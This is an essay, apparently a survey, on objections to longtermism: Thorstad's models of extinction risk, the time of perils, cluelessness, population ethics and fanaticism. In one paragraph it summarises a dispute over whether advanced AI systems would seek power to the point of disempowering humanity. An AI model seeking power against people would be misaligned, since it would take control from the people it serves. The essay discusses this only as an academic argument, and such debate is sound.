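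### What it is worth to survive this century

Tarsney leaves the rate open, but many longtermists have said that the current risk of catastrophe is very high. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks was a 19% chance of extinction. Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a higher risk makes it less important to reduce the risk, although the opposite seems natural.

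David Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human life is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, after which nothing has any value. We get the value of this century only if we survive it, which has probability 1 − *r*. We get the value of the next only if we survive both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

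*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

That comes to four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries' worth if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by some fraction *f*, without affecting later risks. Our chance of surviving the century goes up by *f* × *r*. If we survive, we get this century, worth *v*, and then face a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

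*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The risk cancels out. If *r* is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to our chance of survival, which is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.1*v*. If *r* is 2%, cutting it by a tenth adds only 0.2 points, but survival is now worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century, because the next century would be as dangerous as this one would have been.

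Some obvious changes to the model don't help much. If we measure cuts in percentage points rather than as fractions of the risk, a one-point cut is worth less when risk is high, because the future it protects is likely to be shorter. Even an act that cut the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk were 20% per century. Centuries might also become more valuable as the population grows. Suppose the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one, the hundredth 10,000 times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth nearly 50,000*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5*v* if it is 20%.

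A century of human life is enormously valuable, and Thorstad grants that reducing extinction risk may still be worth doing. Suppose a century is worth ten billion lives, and that $1 billion could cut this century's risk by a thousandth of its current level. On the simple model that is worth ten million lives, or $100 each, which is far cheaper than the $4,000 it takes to save a life with bednets. If $1 billion cut the risk by only a hundred-thousandth of its current level, each life would cost $10,000 and bednets would be the better use of money. The comparison therefore depends on how well longtermist projects work, and longtermists no longer have the enormous margin that let them be vague about this.

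Thorstad doesn't accept the high estimates of risk himself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes a leading argument that advanced AI systems would disempower humanity. Power is useful for almost any goal, but in his view it does not follow that AI systems would pursue it to the point of catastrophe, any more than the usefulness of money makes most people rob banks. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o refused when he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That refusal is better evidence that the model can identify the right answer than of how a more capable model would behave. In any case, his two arguments work against each other, because if AI is less dangerous than people fear, there is less risk to remove but a longer future to protect.

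### The time of perils

In the simple model, the danger never passes. Many people who think current risk is high would reject that assumption. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation goes through a dangerous period when it first acquires the technology to destroy itself, and that civilisations that survive this period are much safer afterwards. The time of perils hypothesis is that we are in such a period, and that risk will fall to a low level if we survive it.

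If that is right, most of the value returns. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% for ever. A future at the lower risk is worth about 10,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth adds two percentage points to our chance of surviving it, and we then have an 80% chance of getting through the second dangerous century, so the gain is about

0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000*v* = 160*v*.

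On the simple model the same cut was worth 0.1*v*. Thorstad works out how the gain changes with the length of the dangerous period and the level of risk afterwards:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The danger therefore has to end soon, and the period after it has to be very safe. Even a 1% risk per century would be far too high.

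Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the same paper, examines three reasons to expect such a fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares it to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would cut the risk by enough. Even a country with only 5% of the world's people would have just twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it acted for everyone instead of for its own citizens, and India and China each have more than 15%. Going from 20% to 0.01% means cutting the risk by a factor of 2,000. (More reason to act might of course produce a larger fall in risk than that comparison suggests, but someone would need to show how.)

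The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers what Thorstad considers probably the best argument. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Something similar may happen with pollution, which in some countries seems to rise with income and then fall. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. It also assumes that societies spend their money optimally, when each country would rather let others pay for global safety. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

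Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at about one in 10,000, so removing them would hardly change his one-in-six estimate of total risk. It is less clear that distance would protect anyone from a hostile AI system. Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting a single authority in charge of managing risks. That leaves a large gap, because Greaves and MacAskill's case for longtermism also looks strongest on AI.

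Longtermists can reply that they only need the hypothesis to have a reasonable chance of being true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that, after two dangerous centuries, the risk will fall to one in ten million per century, which would let humanity last about a billion years. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth around 160,000*v* if that happened, or 1,600*v* in expectation. The expected value would fall to the simple model's 0.1*v* only if they put the chance at less than about one in 1.6 million. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's warning against overconfidence about the next billion years.

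The same reply works on a smaller scale when people disagree about a constant risk. If a risk of 10% per century and a risk of 1% seem equally credible, the future is worth either 9*v* or 99*v*, for an average of 54*v*. A constant risk of 1.8% would give the same value, and that is much closer to the lower estimate of risk. Thorstad's objections to the arguments for a time of perils seem good, but they mostly show that the arguments are incomplete. To defeat the longtermist's expected-value calculation, he would need to show that a long, safe future is extremely improbable, which is much harder. The drawback for the longtermist is that most of the value again comes from a scenario they think unlikely.

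### Alleged mistakes in the arithmetic

Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accuses longtermists of three errors in their estimates.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the risk over all of history. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, or 10^16 lives in all, and calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. This is right only if the reduction applies to the total risk over all ten million centuries. But if the risk per century is constant, it must fall to about two in a million for humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a draft of the same paper, points out that this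 is about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists believe we face now. So a reduction that looks tiny is in fact very large, and most of it would have to happen in centuries we can't control.

The second is to ignore the other ways humanity might die out. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the effect of spending $250 billion on preventing biological catastrophes, assuming that this cut the biological risk by 1% and that ten billion people would otherwise be alive for the next million years. On their most favourable figures, each year of life saved would cost 12.5 cents. But people who survive a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war. If the total risk is 20% per century, surviving this century gives humanity an expected five more centuries instead of 10,000, and if the spending affects only this century's risk, the cost per year of life rises 2,000 times,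 to $250. Good global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

Both corrections matter a lot if the risk stays high for ever, but much less if it might fall. The cautious estimate by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley already gives humanity only a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years. That would be absurdly high if the risk were certain to stay at 20% a century, but someone could reach the same figure by assuming a 0.1% chance that the risk becomes negligible. Thorstad's paper largely sets the time of perils aside, so his dispute with longtermists on these two points depends on how likely a time of perils is.

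The third alleged error is to assume that a surviving population will stay large. Thorstad says standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will eventually fall well below a billion. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden raise a related problem in a chapter that Alexandrie outlines in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025). Extinction would mean the loss of all current and future lives. If a catastrophe killed 10% of people and the population never recovered, about 10% of all future lives would be lost too. Preventing that catastrophe would save as many future lives for each current life saved as preventing extinction would. So extinction deserves special priority only if the population would at least partly recover from smaller disasters, as Parfit's comparison of the two wars assumed.

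Alexandrie and Eden looked at three models of how birth rates respond to a disaster. If a disaster killed people but left buildings and machines standing, only the model based on Thomas Malthus's ideas clearly predicted a recovery. If it destroyed people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of them did. A longtermist could accept this and conclude that preventing smaller catastrophes matters more than they thought, since doing so would also affect a vast number of future lives.

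### Two kinds of cluelessness

Thorstad and Tarsney assume that we can put a probability on the effects of our actions. James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we know almost nothing about most of these effects. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, not knowing that Adolf Hitler will be one of her descendants. Much smaller acts have effects like this. If you help someone across the road and hold up traffic for a few seconds, some drivers get home slightly later, and different children may be conceived. Those children will have descendants, so the effects continue for as long as there are people.

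Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this kind of ignorance is harmless. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might leaving them on the kerb, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The unforeseeable effects cancel out when we work out the expected value, so the foreseeable benefit can decide the matter. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. (Lenman doubted that having no evidence either way entitles us to treat two possibilities as equally likely.)

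Greaves worries more about complex cluelessness, where we have some reasons to expect good long-term effects, other reasons to expect bad ones, and no idea how to weigh them. Saving children's lives with bednets may increase the population, or reduce it if parents have fewer children once they expect them to survive. A larger population might produce more new ideas, or do more damage to the climate. These considerations are not symmetric, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

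If we can't settle on one probability for such effects, we might use a range. Suppose bednets do 1 unit of good in the near future, and their far-future effects range from −100 to +100, depending on which reasonable probabilities we use. The total is between −99 and +101. If the nets did 10 units of near-future good instead, the total would be between −90 and +110, and we still couldn't tell whether they did more good than harm. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen combined ranges like this with a rule that permits any option unless some alternative is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. He argued for a conclusion that few people who care about doing the most good would welcome: giving to the Against Malaria Foundation may be no more required than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

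A longtermist can point out that cluelessness is no reason to go back to bednets, since they are the standard example of an intervention whose long-term effects nobody can judge. Tarsney (2020), in a draft of *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, adds that if the long-term side effects of helping people today turned out to matter most, this would determine which projects longtermists should support without refuting longtermism. Someone who prefers bednets might answer that we should set aside effects whose direction nobody can judge and act on the ones we can foresee, but they would then need a principle for deciding which effects to set aside.

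Longtermists can also look for projects whose long-term effects are clearly good. Preventing extinction seems the best candidate, because the difference between survival and extinction is so large and lasts so long. But Tarsney's draft notes that a civilisation might last for millions of years and still drift unpredictably between good and bad conditions, so that its expected value is close to zero. Preventing extinction could then affect the far future for a very long time without making it much better in expectation.

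### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Calculating expected value requires a list of possible outcomes, and our list is certainly incomplete. Tarsney notes that most of the existential risks that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago. Someone in 1900 who carefully estimated the long-term effects of funding physics research would have left out nuclear war entirely, rather than underestimated its probability, because they had never thought of it.

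We have not thought of many of the outcomes that matter, and we can describe others only in the vaguest terms. Philosophers call this unawareness. Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 essay series, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, argues that it makes complex cluelessness much worse. On this view, our estimates of an act's total value should be so imprecise that they give us no reason to prefer one act to another.

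One reply is that survival is useful whatever we have failed to foresee, because survivors can respond to surprises. This is a good reason to keep options open for the next few generations. It is a weaker reason over a million years, since the surprises could include terrible futures that only a surviving civilisation could bring about. Longtermists often argue from humility that nobody should give a billion-year future or a settled galaxy a probability close to zero. The same humility applies to outcomes nobody has described, but it gives us no way to judge whether those outcomes are likely to be good or bad.

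## Whether possible people have the claims the argument gives them

Some critics accept that the future may be vast and that we can influence it, but deny that people who might never exist matter in the way longtermists think. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, Kieran Setiya (2022) points out that if humanity survives for another million years at a tenth of its present population, about eight trillion more people will live. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save eight million lives in expectation, so someone who simply adds up wellbeing must choose that cut over saving a million people who are alive today. Setiya thinks MacAskill's case rests on contentious claims in population ethics, above all the claim that adding happy people makes the world better.

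### Making people happy and making happy people

Michael Plant's (2023) review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, gives one reason to accept Narveson's idea that creating happy people is neutral. MacAskill says people thousands of years away matter just as much as people thousands of miles away. Plant replies that people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, whereas almost everyone in the far future is hypothetical, because our choices affect whether they will ever exist. It is hard to see how we could harm someone who never exists. So Plant can agree that when people live doesn't affect how much they matter, and still doubt that hypothetical people count.

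If neutrality is right, small risks of extinction do not outweigh everything else, as Setiya concludes in a passage that Katie Steele (2022) quotes in *Neutrality about creating good lives*. We should still do more to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, but for the sake of people who will exist.

Broome showed why "neutral" can't mean "equally good", so most philosophers take it to mean that the world with the extra person is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as the world without them. They call two such worlds incommensurable. Steele uses an example from Rabinowicz to show what follows. The numbers are levels of wellbeing, and the names are added here.

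| World | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 4 | never exists |
| E | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| F | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| G | 3 | 3 | never exists |

Adding Cat to D gives E, so by neutrality E is not worse than D. F is better than E, because it has more total wellbeing and shares it equally. F therefore can't be worse than D. But F differs from D only in that Bob has one point less and Cat exists. Her existence was supposed to be neutral, yet it stops Bob's loss from making the world worse. It can also stop a gain from making the world better. Going from G to E gives Bob an extra point and adds Cat at 1, but similar reasoning shows that E is not better than G.

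Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". Climate change will probably have a large effect on how many people ever live, so he thinks anyone who accepts neutrality has to conclude that climate change is probably not bad. Steele finds a similar problem with Setiya's use of neutrality. It removes the enormous gap between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, but it plausibly also makes world peace and extinction incommensurable, even though peace is far better for everyone alive and people born later would have excellent lives.

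One response is to restrict neutrality, as Melinda Roberts (2025) does in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, where adding people is neutral only if no other outcome would be better for them. If F is available, Cat could have had 3 instead of 1, so adding her at 1 need not be neutral and the argument fails at its first step. The drawback is that whether E is worse than D now depends on what else was possible.

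*Puzzles for everyone*, a reply to Setiya, objects that neutrality makes a future utopia no better than a lifeless rock. A good enough party for people alive now could then make up for the extinction of everyone who would have come later. If Cleopatra had made that choice, nobody alive today would have existed. The reply also points out that almost nobody is neutral about adding good years to their own life. A defender can say that someone who dies young loses those years, while a person who never exists loses nothing. That seems right about who suffers a loss, but it shows that the lifeless rock is no worse only if an outcome has to be worse *for someone* to be worse.

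### Different choices, different people

Many person-affecting views start from that condition, and it leads to the non-identity problem. *Wrongful Life* (McMahan 2001) describes a couple who ask a doctor to screen them for a genetic defect before they conceive. The doctor carelessly tells them there is no risk. Suppose they have a child with a moderately severe cognitive impairment, but with the right diagnosis they would have had treatment, conceived a few months later and had a different child. The actual child can't complain that a careful doctor would have given them a better life, because that child would not have existed. Most people still think the carelessness made things worse.

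Over a few centuries, our choices change who exists almost everywhere. Plant imagines a policy that leads to Bob's birth instead of Angela's. Nobody is better off as a result, even if Bob is happier than Angela would have been. Plant therefore thinks that, strictly speaking, we cannot make far-future people's lives go better, because we can only cause different people to exist. On a strict person-affecting view, a government that ruins the climate of the year 2500 makes things worse for hardly anyone alive then, as long as their lives are still worth living.

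This is also a problem for critics of longtermism. Setiya wants us to improve the lives of those who will exist, but our choices affect which people those will be, for almost everyone alive in 2500. To care about that century at all, we have to compare how well off its people will be, whoever they are. Steele considers comparing total wellbeing when two futures contain the same number of people, and being neutral only about differences in number. Someone who accepts this can condemn ruining the climate without thinking we should fill the galaxy with people.

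But they have also accepted a large part of longtermism, including Greaves and MacAskill's argument that AI could determine whether a large future population flourishes or suffers. A strict person-affecting view avoids that argument, and greedy neutrality may avoid it too if the two futures differ in population size.

### Miserable lives and happy ones

Few people are neutral about creating someone who would live in constant agony. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019), Teruji Thomas defines the asymmetry as the view that we ought to avoid creating bad lives but are not required to create good ones. This fits what most people think about having children, but we need to explain why a child's misery would count against having them if their happiness wouldn't count in favour. Johann Frick's answer is that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existing. Similarly,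 you have a reason to keep a promise you've made, but that gives you no reason to make promises.

The asymmetry has a grim implication for large populations. Suppose a future would contain a trillion happy people and a million whose lives are worse than nothing. If only the miserable lives count, it would be better if none of these people ever lived. Letting the happy lives offset the miserable ones avoids this, but then happiness does count for something. Thomas reviews many difficulties in building the asymmetry into a complete theory, especially one that deals plausibly with uncertainty. For anyone who accepts the asymmetry, preventing terrible futures remains a priority and may well be the most important one.

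### Extinction without the missing generations

Extinction would still be harmful under neutrality, because it would kill everyone alive. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* mentions that some people support work on existential risk for this reason alone. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI give a rough idea of how strong the reason is. On those figures, spending $1 billion cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, and assume the catastrophe would kill them all, the money saves 80,000 lives in expectation. That is 0.008 lives per $100, about a third as many as bednets save.

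If the chance of catastrophe were 1% rather than their 0.1%, AI work would save 0.08 lives per $100, more than bednets do. Anyone who takes the experts' higher estimates seriously can therefore support AI work without giving any weight to possible people. On the same calculation, pandemic spending saves far fewer lives per $100 than bednets, but this leaves out the smaller pandemics the spending would prevent.

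Another reason to prevent extinction does not depend on counting lives. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that some philosophers think humanity is itself valuable and that we ought to conserve it. Rupert Read and Émile Torres (2023), in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, compare two worlds that show how this differs from the total view. In one, 20 billion people live at once, wreck everything and party until the end. In the other, a million people live in each generation for 300,000 years, or ten billion in all. If the lives are equally good, the total view favours the first world. Read and Torres prefer the second, and probably many other people do too. But if humanity's continuation is what matters, there is no obvious reason for its value to grow with every extra billion people, so it may not outweigh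 everything else.

### Concern that fades with distance

Even if possible people count, we may be entitled to care more about people closer to us. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Stefan Riedener argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. Riedener thinks that this undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism, but that we should still do much more for the far future than we do now.

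Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a formula for such partial concern. It began as an account of what an AI system should care about when it can be copied or updated, but Hendrycks applies it to people too. An agent judges an outcome by

*S* = Σ *c* × *w*,

which means multiplying each individual's wellbeing, *w*, by their connectedness to the agent, *c*, and adding up the results. Connectedness measures how much of what makes the agent distinctive, such as memories, values and relationships, the other individual carries. It is high for your child and low, but not zero, for a stranger. It tends to fade over time, because information degrades as people pass it on.

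Giving each future person a small weight would not stop the future from dominating. If each of the 100 trillion people in the cautious estimate counted for a millionth as much as your neighbour, together they would still count for as much as 100 million neighbours. Hendrycks avoids this by dividing the credit for anything that several individuals share, so that at any one time the weights never add up to more than 1. Trillions of strangers then cannot outweigh everyone else through numbers alone. But the same rule applies to strangers alive now, so a famine victim's suffering would count for less simply because more people shared the same things with you. Someone who adopts this formula to escape longtermism therefore also loses much of the case for donating bednets.

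Partiality more plausibly limits how much we must give than determines where we should give it. Parents can put their own children first and still have some money left for charity. If they have no tie to the children whom bednets would save, they need some other reason to prefer those children to future people. Riedener would say that being alive at the same time is already a tie.

### Small benefits to very many people

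Read and Torres also object to adding up happiness. In their small-scale version of the Repugnant Conclusion, MacAskill has to prefer adding 20,000 people at happiness level 1 to doubling the happiness of 100 people already at 100. They think most of us can see that the extra people would not improve the world. Plant notes that MacAskill adopts a critical-level view with a low but positive level, so adding lives at 1 might not count as an improvement. In any case, the example gives no reason to doubt that we should make future people's lives better.

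Another objection is that the benefit to each possible person may be too small to count against a death. Many people think no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. If a project to prevent extinction raises the chance that future people will exist by one in a million, each of them gains, on average, about 42 minutes of an eighty-year life, and perhaps no number of such gains can outweigh a child's life. But bednets also give many people a small chance of a large benefit, since nobody knows which child a net will save. And if the extinction project succeeds, each future person gets a whole life. The objection therefore has to treat the two cases differently, most likely because the children already exist, which again relies on neutrality.

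In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson presents impossibility results showing that anyone who rejects longtermism on moral grounds, whatever the facts turn out to be, has to accept severe theoretical drawbacks. Wilkinson suspects these are worse than accepting longtermism. Steele and Wilkinson both think critics would do better to dispute the factual claims longtermism relies on.

### Whether the argument licenses harm

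Other critics are more worried about what people might do in the name of the far future. Alice Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that if even a tiny cut in extinction risk is so valuable, it would seem to justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions. Crary grants that not all longtermists contemplate such means, but thinks they offer few safeguards against them. Torres had already argued that longtermists would have to be willing to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons if that would prevent extinction.

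*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* replies that this is a familiar objection to every form of consequentialism and that longtermists need not be consequentialists. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* adds that Torres quotes selectively. Bostrom did write that the first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk, but he was describing what follows for "standard utilitarians", and he isn't one.

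In the discussion of *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a proposal to give the future less weight, one commenter argued that we should rule out atrocities because they almost never bring the promised benefits. Otherwise any good cause could seem to justify them, and someone might kidnap businessmen to pay for better school lunches. Another commenter answered that the value of school lunches at least limits how much harm could seem worthwhile. That limit matters because a constraint that gives way when the stakes are high enough offers little protection against someone who thinks 10^24 lives are at stake. Longtermists who rely on constraints need them to be absolute or very nearly so, as Greaves and MacAskill say they are for atrocities.

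Neglect is harder to rule out, because someone can neglect people without violating any constraint. Crary objects to the argument that climate change should rank below AI and engineered pathogens because some people would survive it. Climate change is already killing and displacing people, and racialised and Indigenous groups suffer most. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* answers that longtermists are deciding where a little extra money would do the most good. When the paper appeared, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to climate work, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. A donor can think society should spend far more on the climate and still give to pandemic prevention. This is a good answer to the charge of indifference, but it doesn't help the people who go without the donation.

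Crary and Torres also cite a passage in which Beckstead suggests that saving a life in a rich country may matter more than saving one in a poor country. The same reply explains that Beckstead was discussing indirect effects on future generations, other things equal, and that donations go further in poor countries. This is fair to Beckstead, but it leaves the uncomfortable implication that counting future people equally can, in principle, mean favouring people who are already well off.

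Some of Crary's criticisms would apply even if longtermism were true. For example, wealthy donors can use tax-exempt charities to shape public priorities with very little accountability. That is a reason to change who controls the money, at other large foundations too. Crary also rejects comparing populations from a detached point of view, because she thinks we can't understand an injustice such as racism without knowing its history. For her, this makes the debate about neutrality empty. She is probably right that totals of wellbeing leave out a lot that matters. But climate policy and nuclear strategy affect how many people will live, so a government's choices will shape future populations even if it refuses to compare them.

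Read and Torres recommend "long-term thinking", which means taking responsibility for whoever comes after us without trying to maximise their number. They favour lower birth rates, less emphasis on economic growth and moratoriums on dangerous technologies, including advanced AI. According to *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, many longtermists would also slow technology down if they could, but doubt that anyone can stop it. So the two sides' disagreement about AI is at least partly about what is feasible.

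### Giving the future a limited share

In his book, MacAskill defends only the claim that the long-term future is *a* key moral priority. Plant objects that this is too vague and doesn't follow from MacAskill's premises, which are that future people count, that there could be many of them and that we can make their lives better. The same could be said of philosophers, but nobody would conclude that helping them is a key moral priority. Anyone defending a weaker longtermism needs to specify how much the future counts.

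*Towards a Weaker Longtermism* tentatively suggests giving the near term and the far future about equal weight. The limit applies to the future as a whole, not to each future person. If all future generations together count for as much as the eight billion people alive now, cutting the risk of imminent extinction by one in a million would be worth 16,000 lives rather than 100 million, and half of that value would come from people alive today. That is still a strong reason to spend more on preventing extinction, but each project would have to compete with what the same money could do now.

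A commenter, recalling a talk by Toby Ord, explained that giving the near term and the far future equal weight does not mean splitting the budget equally between them. Suppose project A scores 100 for the near term and 0 for the far future, project B scores 70 for both, and project C scores 0 and 100. Splitting the money equally between A and C scores 50 for both the near term and the far future. Someone who weights the two equally should put everything into B.

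The post concedes that it has no strong justification for choosing one half. One commenter thought it wildly unlikely that utilitarian reasoning would arrive at 50%, or at 25% or 75%, but saw nothing wrong with such a figure as a compromise between the part of a person that cares about galaxies and the part that cares about ice cream. On that reading, the figure describes how much of their life someone is willing to give to the future, and doesn't settle how much the future is worth. Ord suggests a modest target for spending on existential risk, about 0.1% of GDP. Plant doubts that accepting longtermism would change our priorities very much, because we already have reason to worry about pandemics, war and AI.

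## Tiny chances of enormous value

Someone could answer every objection so far and still hesitate over the arithmetic. If they accept the total view, trust their probabilities and always choose the option with the highest expected value, a valuable enough outcome can justify pursuing it however small the chance of success. Following this rule consistently, they will sometimes let people die for the sake of a project that is almost sure to fail.

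### One life or a remote chance of a vast future

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a choice called Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. You have $2,000 to give to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets and would certainly use the money to prevent one death. The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, positronium computers could run happy minds for ever. There is a tiny chance that your donation would make this happen.

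Wilkinson's version promises infinitely many lives, but a finite number will do. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, uses a similar case in which the research has a one in 10^18 chance of success and would produce 10^27 happy lives. Its expected value is

10^27 ÷ 10^18 = 10^9,

or a billion lives, against one life from the bednets. The research would still win if the bednets saved a million people. It would also win if its chance of success were one in 10^100, a number larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, provided that success brought more than a million times 10^100 lives.

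Fanaticism is the general claim behind these verdicts. It holds that for every probability *ε* above zero, and every finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* such that

*V* with probability *ε*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.

If value has no upper limit, anyone who maximises expected value has to accept fanaticism, because a probability *ε* of value *V* is better than a certain good *v* whenever *V* is larger than *v*/*ε*. Even if *v* were what *Tiny probabilities of great value* calls Utopia, some Mega Utopia would be so good that a one in a trillion chance of it was better. Wilkinson points out that the average view and several others, like the total view, let value grow without limit, so they also lead to fanaticism when combined with expected value.

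### The devil's trades

Giving up expected value maximisation doesn't remove the problem. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a case in which you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by only 0.1%. You make 50,000 swaps and die that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years of happy life that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

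Each swap looks like a bargain, but the whole series looks like a terrible mistake. The reasoning works for other goods as well:

1. Start with any good for certain.
2. Suppose a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Then there is a better option with a slightly lower probability.
3. Repeat the reasoning with that option. After enough steps, the probability is as low as you like.
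4. Suppose also that "better than" is transitive, which means that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The last option is then better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism. The only ways to avoid it are to deny the assumption in step 2, a position they call timidity, or to give up transitivity. None of the steps uses expected value.

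Most people think each ticket is better than the one before and that the first is better than the last. Giving up transitivity lets both judgements be true, but then someone offered all 50,001 tickets at once can't choose one without passing up a better one.

Timidity sounds more reasonable, since it only requires you to refuse one of the devil's swaps. But you would have to refuse that swap however large the payoff became, and Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show how strange this is. In their example, a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid theory implies that no number of lives saved with a 9.9% chance would be better. The prize is then changed so that 99% of winning draws save 10,000 people and the other 1% save 999, which is plainly an improvement. The next change replaces these numbers with 100,000 and 998, and the changes continue in the same way. After a thousand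 of them, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, the timid theory is wrong. A defender of timidity therefore has to object to at least one change that, in a winning draw, probably saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

Recklessness has costs of its own. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes one toss, the game produces 2 happy lives, if it takes two it produces 4, if three 8, and so on. The expected number of lives is

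½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. The game is therefore better, in expectation, than any result it could possibly have. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory runs into gambles like this or breaks an even more basic rule, that an option whose result is at least as good whatever happens is at least as good overall. They also show, with similarly weak assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Barrett thinks that in practice such a person would do nothing except chase tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, because nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible.

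Sometimes there may be no expected value to maximise. In another game, you gain 2 with probability 1/2, lose 2 with probability 1/4, gain 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on, so that the expected value is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … Adding these terms in a different order can give any total, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence plausibly supports a similar distribution for the value of humanity's future. We could then never rank one option above another by expected value alone. Wilkinson thinks a stronger version of expected value theory can restore the comparisons. Another remedy is to allow some sensitivity to risk.

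*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024) draws a more relaxed lesson from the devil's trades, which is that we can put formal decision theory aside when it leads to a paradox, since humans managed without it for most of their history. That is good advice for someone tempted by the fifty-thousandth ticket, but the argument from the devil's trades assumes so little theory that putting theory aside doesn't answer it. Donors still have to choose between sure things and long shots, and their choices will fit one of the three patterns.

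### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts recklessness, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. Jurors are as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence has a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance is 1 in a million. In another study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This shows that people ignore probabilities that are much too large to ignore, but it is weaker evidence that they should never ignore any probability, however small.

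The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works well only in the long run, and nobody lives long enough to reach it. Wilkinson grants that this may matter when you are choosing for yourself, but replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, and if they all take long shots, some will succeed. But if eight billion people each took one independent gamble at odds of one in 10^18, the chance of even one success would be below one in a hundred million. The reply needs far more decision-makers than that, and Wilkinson thinks the universe may well contain them.

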